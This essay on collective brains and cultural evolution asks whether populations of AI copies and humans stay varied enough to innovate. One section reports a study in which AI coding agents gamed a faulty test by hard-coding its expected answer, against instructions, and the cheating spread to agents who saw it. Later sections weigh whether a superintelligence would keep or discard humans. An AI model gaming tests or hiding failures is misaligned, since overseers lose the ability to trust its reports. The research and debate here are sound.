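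The objection about counting is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since it is hard to measure how many people shared information thousands of years ago. Mark Collard, one of the critics, has also found support for the theory in some societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reviews surveys which found that among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk is a better predictor than population size.

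Laboratory experiments mostly support the theory. One exception is *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, in which people made paper planes after seeing planes from one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations only for those who saw one participant's planes, possibly because more examples overloaded people's working memory. An AI system that can keep many designs in view might not have this problem.

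The historical evidence is too weak to show that larger populations are always more inventive, but the model shows how selecting the best of many varied attempts can overcome copying errors.

### When separation helps

Henrich's model has a single scale of skill, so it can't represent two different approaches that someone might combine. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game in which progress eventually required such a combination. Players tried to find a cure for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. They began with six ingredients, which allow 56 mixtures. One mixture unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to go further.

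The researchers put 144 students into groups of six and gave each player 72 trials. In the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five players' mixtures and scores after every trial. The researchers split each of the other 12 groups into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three trials.

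| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But as soon as one player found a good mixture, the others tended to copy it, and switching to the other path would have lowered their scores. These groups found their best mixtures after only 35 trials on average. All seven partly connected groups that discovered both A3 and B3 later combined them.

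Five partly connected groups failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to follow the same path, so they had nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but converged after the visits. Separation therefore makes variety possible but doesn't guarantee it, and contact can destroy it before anyone uses it.

The result also depends on the design of the game. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players searched a map on which they could reach any point at any time, and better-connected groups did better. In the virus game, players could copy a mixture perfectly, so small groups, unlike real groups, didn't risk losing what they knew. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) presented a later model and found that an intermediate amount of separation led to the most progress. Muthukrishna and Henrich agree that too much connection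 can reduce variety, but think human societies are still far from that point.

### Is a million copies a million minds?

A million copies of one model can do as much work as a million workers, but whether they produce as many new ideas depends on how much their attempts differ.

Biologists distinguish the number of animals in a population from its effective size, which determines how much genetic variety the population can keep. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) applies this distinction to culture and studies how effective size depends on how people learn and who is connected to whom. If a million copies of an AI all take their ideas from the same few successful copies, their effective size could be very small.

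In Henrich's model, β is the spread in learners' attempts, and it is small when learners tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of an AI model often do. A skill with an α/β of 8 takes about 1,700 learners to sustain. If the learners' attempts were half as varied, α/β would be 16 and sustaining the skill would take about 5 million learners.

However, computers can copy a program or a set of weights exactly, so α could be close to zero for many AI skills. An isolated group of AI systems would then not lose what it knew, and its expected improvement per generation would be about β(0.577 + ln N). That is 7.5 for a thousand learners with a spread (β) of 1, and 7.2 for a million learners with half the spread. In this model, if a thousand learners start with a spread of 0.5, doubling the spread helps slightly more than multiplying the population by a thousand.

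AI systems could still progress much faster than people, because a generation of them might last minutes instead of decades. Even if a more varied population progressed more per generation, that would matter little if the less varied one went through thousands of generations in the same time. But speed would not help with a problem like the virus game if all the copies improved along the same path, just as the similar programs in Hong and Page's simulation got stuck at the same points.

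### Learning between people and machines

Researchers use the term machine culture for culture that machines generate or help to pass on. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how AI affects the three processes of cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. Generative AI adds variation as an independent source of innovation. Recommender systems influence transmission by changing whom people learn from. AI also affects selection, in which some ideas become common and others disappear. People's preferences, in turn, influence how machines develop.

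Go provides the best evidence that people can learn from a machine's discoveries. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to judge their quality. Human play improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. Players also made new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than before. This measure favours players who imitate programs, but it is probably a good guide because the program is much stronger than any person. The machine's innovations also led players to develop new moves of their own, so they weren't only memorising its moves.

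In this case the new ideas made people more varied, at least for a time. The study gives no evidence that Go programs learned anything in return.

People don't always keep what they learn from machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated an AI's better, unintuitive solutions, but the people who learned after them did not adopt the strategy. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) identifies conditions under which such discoveries last. People must be unlikely to find the strategy by themselves, but able to learn it, teach it to others and easily recognise its advantage. In an experiment and a simulation that met these conditions, people understood the machine's strategies and passed them on.

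Similar conditions probably apply when machines learn from people. An AI system can easily read and copy a human idea, but it also has to recognise that the idea is worth keeping. If it accepts only ideas that immediately improve its score, it will, like the fully connected students, reject ideas that lead to improvements only after further steps.

Mixing people and machines can also reduce variety. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. The researchers found that AI-assisted work moves towards fields that already have a lot of data.

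The comparison is observational, so ambitious scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI. The data also cover several decades and include methods much older than today's language models. Still, the pattern fits the theory that a population explores less when everyone chases the same visible successes.

### Culture among AI agents

AI systems can also build on one another's discoveries without people taking part. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and others used reinforcement learning to train successive generations of agents, letting each generation learn from the one before. Agents whose training balanced this social learning with independent exploration outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

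In the same year, Eleni Nisioti and others tested the effect of connections within groups of language models playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected groups, much as in Derex and Boyd's experiment, so the benefit of partial separation doesn't depend on the players being human.

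Bad practices can spread between agents in the same way as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test required.

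Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

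Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings held the share to 12%.

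Copying whatever succeeds drives progress in Henrich's model, but it worked against these agents because a faulty test determined what counted as success. The experiments also show that copies of one model can behave quite differently when they have seen different things, and then become alike once they share a record.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, avoided the problem and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team with several kinds of models may be harder to mislead than a team of copies. But which model resists copying cheats may depend on the task. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

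The cheating did not become a lasting tradition either. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference. These agents had fixed weights and mostly started afresh, so their culture could last only as long as the records they shared. If developers trained later models on those records, both good and bad practices might last much longer.

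### People, or any separate population?

The theory does not require the members of a collective brain to be human. Henrich's equation includes only the number of learners, how much they lose in copying, and how widely their attempts vary. The students in the virus game all started with the same ingredients, and the successful groups became varied because they spent time apart. A developer could separate groups of AI systems in the same way, let each learn from its own experience, and connect them occasionally.

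Separate groups repeat one another's work and miss improvements that others have already found. A company under pressure to improve its product will be tempted to share every success with all its systems immediately. People already live in many partly separate communities with different languages, occupations and problems, and AI developers don't have to pay to create these communities. That could make people a cheap source of variety for AI, though it wouldn't make them indispensable.

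Separate groups of AI systems might also start on the same path if they came from the same model. Suppose three groups play the virus game and each independently chooses path A with a probability of 90%. The chance that all three follow the same path is

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%.

If people replace one of the groups and are equally likely to choose either path, the chance falls to 41%. An AI system with different training would help just as much if it were equally likely to choose either path.

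Even a visitor who had discovered only B1 could show an advanced group that a second path existed, and the group could then explore it much faster than the visitor. But the group would have to accept lower scores for a while. A developer who already knew about path B wouldn't need a visitor, because they could assign one group of AI systems to it.

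## Do people who rely on AI remain an independent source?

People can add variety to an AI system, or correct its errors, only to the extent that AI hasn't already shaped what they think. Suppose 100 people and an AI each estimate a quantity, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. The average of the people's estimates has an error variance of 0.01. If each person instead reports the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's, their individual error variance falls to 0.5, so everyone has a good reason to do this. But the error variance of their average rises to about 0.25, because every answer contains half of the AI's error.

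### AI text on the web

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues' *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, and corrected for human text that detectors wrongly flag and AI text they miss. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

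*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The analysis counted every page that scored 0.2 or more on Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and they aren't a random sample.

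In checks also published by Pew Research Center, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which were probably false alarms. It agreed with a second Pangram model on 96% of pages, but two models that label most pages as human will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

Much of the gap between 10% and 24% probably comes from AI text that Pew's detector missed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They found more AI text in English than in other languages, so language doesn't explain the gap.

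Neither figure measures how many human authors still think independently. A flagged page may report a person's own findings in prose that AI has polished. On the other hand, *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films of all time and then writes the article without further help. A detector would not flag that article, although its substance came from the model.

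### Paid raters and survey respondents

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Others may have done the same without being caught.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use more directly. In summer 2025 they ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two platforms that recruit paid participants. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. Two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

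When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with 1 of the 153 others. The others most often chose relatives or friends. On a question about personal data, the typical flagged answer covered four themes, compared with one for the other answers, but the flagged answers were more similar to one another.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. That figure covers all the surveys they had taken, which may be why it is much higher than 8%. Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that AI agents passed only 17% of the time.

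Some AI-written text ends up in research data. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of the 44 had kept such answers without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

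### Do people start to write and think alike?

Experiments are better evidence than pasted AI answers of whether AI changes what people write and think themselves. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal and others gave people in India and the United States AI suggestions as they typed, and the Indian participants' writing moved closer to American styles.

In a 2024 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people wrote essays alone, with a base model, or with a model tuned on human feedback. Only the tuned model made different authors' essays more alike, which fits the evidence that preference tuning reduces variety. The similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as essays written alone.

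Using AI can also shift people's opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and others asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later opinion survey also shifted towards it.

The evidence on speech is only observational. Hiromu Yakura and others found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release, but some speakers may have been reading from scripts that AI helped write.

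AI can also introduce people to ideas they would not have considered otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment with 2,190 people in which a three-turn conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points. The effect lasted at least two months. Professional Go players developed new moves of their own after studying Go programs. Someone who asks a chatbot about personal data may learn of issues they hadn't thought of.

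However, people can become both better informed and more alike, as when many people ask the same chatbot for ideas. The people who gave up a conspiracy theory presumably became more accurate, but they also moved towards the model's view, so they might be less likely to notice if the model were wrong about something related.

### Fewer public questions and answers

People also seem to publicly share less of what they know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

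The best-known case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and others estimated that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics.

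The drop could have other causes. Stack Overflow was already losing activity before ChatGPT, and its moderators put off newcomers by closing questions that repeat earlier ones. The comparison accounts for causes that affected all the sites, but not for problems specific to Stack Overflow. Even so, a slow decline in the site's appeal wouldn't explain a sudden drop just after ChatGPT appeared.

Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as beginners did, and the ratings of the remaining posts didn't change significantly. These findings suggest that chatbots didn't take over only the repetitive questions, whose loss would do the public little harm.

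Many of the missing questions now go to chatbots. AI developers may train on those conversations, as OpenAI does with some users' chats, but other programmers can't read the answers or correct them.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues show how shared knowledge could shrink even when everyone acts sensibly. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and personal knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. General knowledge is the same for everyone and gradually goes out of date, and personal knowledge is useless without it.

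The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge. The precision of a person's knowledge of their own situation is

Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ,

where 1/σ² is what they know at the start, e is the effort they put into learning, λ is how much they learn per unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's personal advice. In the simplest version, the person's payoff is

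U = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α.

G is the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth, and the last term is the burden of effort. Better advice raises the starting value of Y, so further effort adds less and people put in less.

Effort also produces general knowledge as a by-product. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system, but a public explanation could help thousands of others. If E is everyone's combined effort, k is the public information each unit produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, then

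1/X_next = 1/(X + kE) + Σ².

Each person contributes a negligible share of E, so nobody considers their effect on it when deciding whether to ask the AI. Each person gains by asking, so E falls and X shrinks for everyone. Because G(X) multiplies the benefit of personal knowledge, a lower X makes learning even less worthwhile, and effort falls again.

Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. They increase their effort until one more unit costs as much as the benefit B it brings, which gives

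e = B^ε, with ε = 1/(α − 1).

When the level of knowledge, X, is close to zero, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². The benefit of effort is proportional to √X, so people supply effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If X falls to a hundredth of an already low level, the effort needed falls to 1/10,000 of what it was. If ε is 5, actual effort falls to 1/100,000 of what it was, so knowledge keeps disappearing. If ε is 2, actual effort falls only to 1/100, so knowledge recovers.

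When ε is above 4, a community's general knowledge can settle at a high level or collapse to zero. More accurate AI advice raises the starting level of general knowledge the community needs to avoid collapse, and if the advice is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting level. When ε is below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't create this risk of collapse.

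### Which assumptions produce the collapse

An ε above 4 is a very strong assumption, because it means that if AI halved the benefit of learning, people would cut their effort by more than 93%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure ε, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out, and they acknowledge that effort responds less in fields such as medicine, where training is compulsory.

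The basic model also assumes that AI never adds to general knowledge, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict. In an extension of the model, AI contributes a fixed amount in every period, so knowledge can't fall to zero, but better personal advice still reduces it. This result assumes that AI's advice improves but its rate of discovery doesn't. If both improved together, general knowledge might grow even as people learned less. But more of that knowledge would come from AI, so people would still be a less independent check on AI.

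In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the generations of people in the model are identical and don't overlap. This matters because even a small group of people who kept learning without reward would stop knowledge from reaching zero, just as a fixed contribution from AI does.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models how relying on AI could reduce the variety of what people know. In the model, people can learn by traditional methods or use a cheaper AI-assisted process that favours typical ideas over unusual ones. The public's beliefs depend on the 100 most recent things people have learned. When the AI-assisted process was 20% cheaper, those beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as they did without a discount. Peterson notes that people may still seek out unusual knowledge if they think it is worth the cost.

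A third model gives a more hopeful result. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and others on Rogers' paradox, in which copying others is easier than learning for oneself but brings a population no lasting benefit, because too few people are left to notice that the world has changed. Adding an AI that learns from the population doesn't remove the paradox. But the paradox disappears if people can override the AI and learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails, which requires them to notice the failure.

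### Protecting independence

Recording where data came from helps most when someone would otherwise paste in a model's answer, which is why Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk it probably reduced AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Researchers still can't tell from a keystroke record whether a typed list of films came from a chatbot. Text reliably dated to before ChatGPT's release doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to preserve it.

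Collecting people's judgements before showing them the AI's answer takes very little extra work. The hybrid confirmation tree relies on this order. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who had seen Claude's suggestions corrected far fewer of its errors than people who hadn't. Participants can still revise their answers after seeing the AI's, as long as someone keeps both versions.

This doesn't undo what people have absorbed from AI over the previous year, but using a wider range of AI systems might help. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that, in their model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system worsens it in at least one respect.

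In the collapse model, nobody is rewarded for adding to general knowledge, so paying for independent work would address the incentive directly. Acemoglu and colleagues instead consider temporarily banning AI advice and then permanently capping its accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes this approach as politically and competitively infeasible in most cases.

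Paying people only by the number of answers rewards them for asking a chatbot. A buyer could instead pay for how much a person's answer improves the AI's estimate when the two are combined. Someone who copied the AI would earn nothing, but someone equally accurate whose errors were independent of the AI's would improve the combined estimate and earn a share of the gain. Prediction markets work roughly this way, since a trader who only repeats the current price can't expect a profit.

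This works only if the right answer eventually becomes known, so it suits forecasts and measurements. Nobody can score a person's report of how much their headache hurts or which of two stories they find more moving. To collect reports like these, a buyer may have to pay for in-person interviews, which cost much more than an online survey.

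## Would a superintelligence need living people as a source of novelty?

Paying people for independent work makes sense only while their contribution is worth more than it costs, and a superintelligence might find something better for less. In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala asked online for arguments, beyond the general benefits of trade, that AI would always need people because it would lack something irreplaceable without them. He had found only two published sources, and one person replied that there were no particularly good arguments of this kind.

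Some arguments about knowledge and novelty deserve more attention than that reply suggests. A superintelligence might find people more interesting than anything else, or too complex to predict. It might also find them useful as an outside check, or they might be the only ones who know certain things.

### Would people be interesting?

Elon Musk thinks that people would be safest with an AI that is as curious as possible. As Shin reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023), he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity. He may well be right, because a civilisation surely contains more learnable structure than a lifeless moon.

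Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could investigate the world without being curious. It could instead calculate the value of information, which is how much better its best choice would turn out, on average, if it first learned the answer to a question.

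Suppose an AI finds a discoloured patch of ground that has a 1% chance of hiding treasure worth 1,000, and digging costs 50. Digging blindly would lose 40 on average, so the AI should leave the ground alone. With a scanner that shows whether the treasure is there, the AI would dig only when it is, and would gain 1% × 950 = 9.5 on average before the price of the scan. A scan that costs 5 is therefore worth buying, even if the AI doesn't enjoy finding things out.

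A system like this would study people only as far as the results improved its decisions, though that could still involve a lot of study. One contributor to Sotala's collection suggested that a superintelligence would study its own origins, including people, to predict what kinds of aliens it might meet. Others answered that each further insight would take more resources than the last, and that a single generation of people might provide more than enough data.

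An AI can also run out of reasons to explore. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine one whose only goal is to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use a million years and a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever. This example assumes that the goal never changes and that the best recipe stays the best. An AI that had rivals, or that valued discovery for its own sake, would have reason to keep exploring. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that language models might come to value exploration for its own sake, but they don't expect this to resemble human curiosity.

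*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also argues that even an AI fascinated by people could do something more interesting with the same matter and energy. The AI would compare people with everything it could build, not just with rocks, as Musk does. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from If Anyone Builds It, uses symmetry as an example. Human bodies are symmetrical and people manufacture wheels, but an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into something far more symmetrical. The essay applies the same argument to Schmidhuber's view that an AI with a taste for simple explanations would love people because they are good at finding them.

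The strength of this reply depends on how much the AI values extra resources. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If each extra unit of energy is worth less to the AI than the last, an AI that already had the rest would gain very little by taking the Earth's share. People would then need to be only slightly interesting, in a way that nothing else was, for the AI to spare them. But if every unit is equally valuable, as it is to the cheesecake eater, people would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the whole planet.

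An AI could also keep detailed records of people instead of the people themselves. Records would satisfy an interest in the past, but they can't contain anything people would have gone on to think or do.

### Does it matter that people are hard to predict?

*AI Needs Us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI trying to learn as much as possible would have to preserve humanity because no model could replace the original. The shortest program that reproduces a person's life might be about as long as a full record of it, so the life would have very high Kolmogorov complexity. Human society may also be computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run.

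Chaos also limits prediction. The post cites a calculation that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe. Suppose each collision multiplies the error by ten. Measuring the balls a million times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only six collisions. If people are similarly chaotic, even a huge increase in ability might not let a superintelligence predict them much further ahead.

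Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, suggests that the limit could be even stricter. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state perfectly, and measuring the state generally destroys it. If people's choices depend on such states in the brain, no machine could assign reliable probabilities to those choices far in advance without making measurements that would change who the person was. Aaronson leaves open whether brains work this way. Neurons might instead form a clean digital layer that a machine could copy.

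But much unpredictable information is useless. A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so the same reasoning would require an AI to build ever larger computers to do so. The post's author replies that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. That answers the objection about pi, which a short program can print, but it wouldn't answer the same objection about coin tosses. A long record of coin tosses has almost the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity and an epiplexity close to zero. The value of observing people depends on how much an AI can learn from them and use, which may be a small part of what it fails to predict.

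The same objection applies to the quantum version. In a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Vanessa Kosoy finds it odd to connect human specialness with being unpredictable and impossible to copy. If unpredictability were useful, an engineer could expose a machine to the same kinds of particles. Aaronson mentions a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, to run powerful AI on noisy analogue hardware, which would make it hard to copy too. Hinton proposed this for safety, but it would also remove this difference between people and machines. Aaronson says that human specialness would not protect people from an AI that doesn't care about it.

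Whether simulations could replace people depends on what the AI is trying to learn. We can't use a weather model to predict whether it will rain in Leeds in two months, but we can study its simulated storms to learn how storms behave. Similarly, simulated people could have useful new ideas even if the real people would have had different ones. An AI would need the real people only to learn what they in particular think and do.

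The AI would also need some real people to check the simulation against, as a commenter on the LessWrong post points out. But a random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of people would make a given choice, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Rare events are a better reason to keep a large population. If an idea occurs to one person in ten million, a sample of 10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including someone who has it, so the check would almost certainly not show that the simulation had missed the idea. The AI would still lose nothing if it could find the idea some other way.

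### An outside check

A system that evaluates itself can make errors it doesn't detect. If it designs the tests for its successor, it will leave out whatever it hasn't considered, and the successor may do the same. KataGo's self-play left it with a weakness that any copy of it would have shared. Scientists guard against shared errors by using different methods. PSW Science's *The 2,438th Meeting of the Society* (2021) reports a lecture in which James Evans of the University of Chicago presented evidence that findings are much more likely to replicate when more distinct methods and researchers have established them.

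The physical world can correct many errors without human help. A badly designed bridge will fall down whatever its designer believes, and a camera can record the collapse.

However, testing a plan against reality requires carrying it out, and some mistakes are irreversible. Another mind can object in advance, so a superintelligence has a reason to consult someone who might see what it has missed. A separately built AI could also play this role, as a program did when it found the flaw in KataGo.

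Standards are harder to check. If a superintelligence's sense of what is interesting changed over many generations, no experiment could show that the new standard was worse. People might notice the change because its discoveries would start to bore them. But a change in taste is a mistake only when judged by some other standard. An AI that wanted to keep its original standard could store an early version of itself and compare itself with that version from time to time. It could then detect later changes, but not faults the early version already had. If the AI didn't want to keep the old standard, it could learn something about people from their boredom, but that boredom would give it no reason to change course.

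### Knowledge scattered among people

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the relevant knowledge is local and temporary, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. Some of it is tacit, meaning people can use it but struggle to put it into words. A planner can't collect all this in time, so the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions. A superintelligence might face the same problem.

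Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can process far more information than a human planner and turn local knowledge into data. Recordings of experts at work can reveal skills the experts couldn't explain, and data from vehicles can show how people drive. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales records. Acemoglu (2023) also thinks that AI may have fundamentally changed Hayek's argument.

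Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also flow in the other direction. A restaurant chain's head office has tacit knowledge of marketing and supply, which AI could make available to an independent owner. That might leave more decisions to local owners, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't gather what they know.

A superintelligence that gathered information through sensors and conversations would still need people to observe or talk to. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* explains that people communicate some of their tacit knowledge through their actions.

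People also have to make the effort to learn local facts. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager's incentive to learn her neighbours' tastes has three parts: the value of her effort in the whole company (weighted 1/3), with head office alone (1/6) and by herself (1/2). If head office owns the café, she can't earn anything from her effort by herself, so the last part disappears. If her effort would otherwise be equally valuable in all three cases, she loses half her incentive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour this kind of central ownership, so an AI might become better at collecting local knowledge while people produced less of it.

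All this matters to a superintelligence that is trying to give people what they want. One with other goals would have little use for facts about ice cream. It would still need local knowledge of soils, ores and machines, but robots on the spot could acquire that. Hayek's reasoning supports having many local observers and decision-makers, but they don't all have to be human.

### Designing varied minds

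In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky's main argument is that variety may be valuable even to a superintelligence, but people wouldn't be the best source of it. A superintelligence could design a wide range of AI minds, which could be much more varied than people and take much less energy to run. They add that working with people already tends to make AI worse at chess, and often at medical diagnosis. More generally, they think it would be a remarkable coincidence if healthy, free people were the most efficient solution to a problem an AI had for its own reasons.

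Designed minds could plausibly be more varied than those of people, who all have similar brains and senses and a shared evolutionary history. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, describes human intelligence as a small corner of what is possible. Hoffman (2015), in *Evolving AI*, suggests that the range of animal minds, including those of the 99% of species now extinct, can help us imagine how AIs might differ.

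The claim about energy is a prediction about future hardware. A human brain uses about 20 watts, less than a modern AI chip. But people also need food, housing and about two decades to grow up, and spend most of their time on things other than answering an AI's questions.

People could have something to offer a superintelligence and still not be worth their upkeep. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924. All the horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. They also point out that an AI might replace people with better trading partners.

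But the argument depends on an unstated premise that a designer can produce minds whose errors are independent of its own. Suppose a superintelligence has a false belief about physics and builds it into the simulated world in which it trains a million different minds. They could differ in language, memory and personality and still all make the same mistake. Averaging their answers wouldn't remove that mistake, just as averaging the answers of copies of one model doesn't remove the errors they share.

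Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Francis Heylighen's view that the distributed intelligence of many minds always outmatches any individual. They reply that an AI could be distributed too, and that copies which communicate perfectly might be better understood as parts of a whole. Such close connection would help the copies coordinate, but they would still be a poor source of second opinions for one another.

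A designer can create minds that lack its blind spots without knowing what those blind spots are. It could choose some features of the minds at random, or let the minds evolve under conditions it doesn't control. For example, the program that beat KataGo learned to use the ring of stones without anyone building that strategy in.

The designer would still have to decide which minds to keep. If it rejected every mind whose answers looked wrong to it, it would discard the most useful critics along with the useless ones. To avoid this, it could test the minds on questions whose answers later become known, and measure how often their errors match its own. This wouldn't work for questions that never get a clear answer, but a superintelligence would have the same problem deciding which people to listen to.

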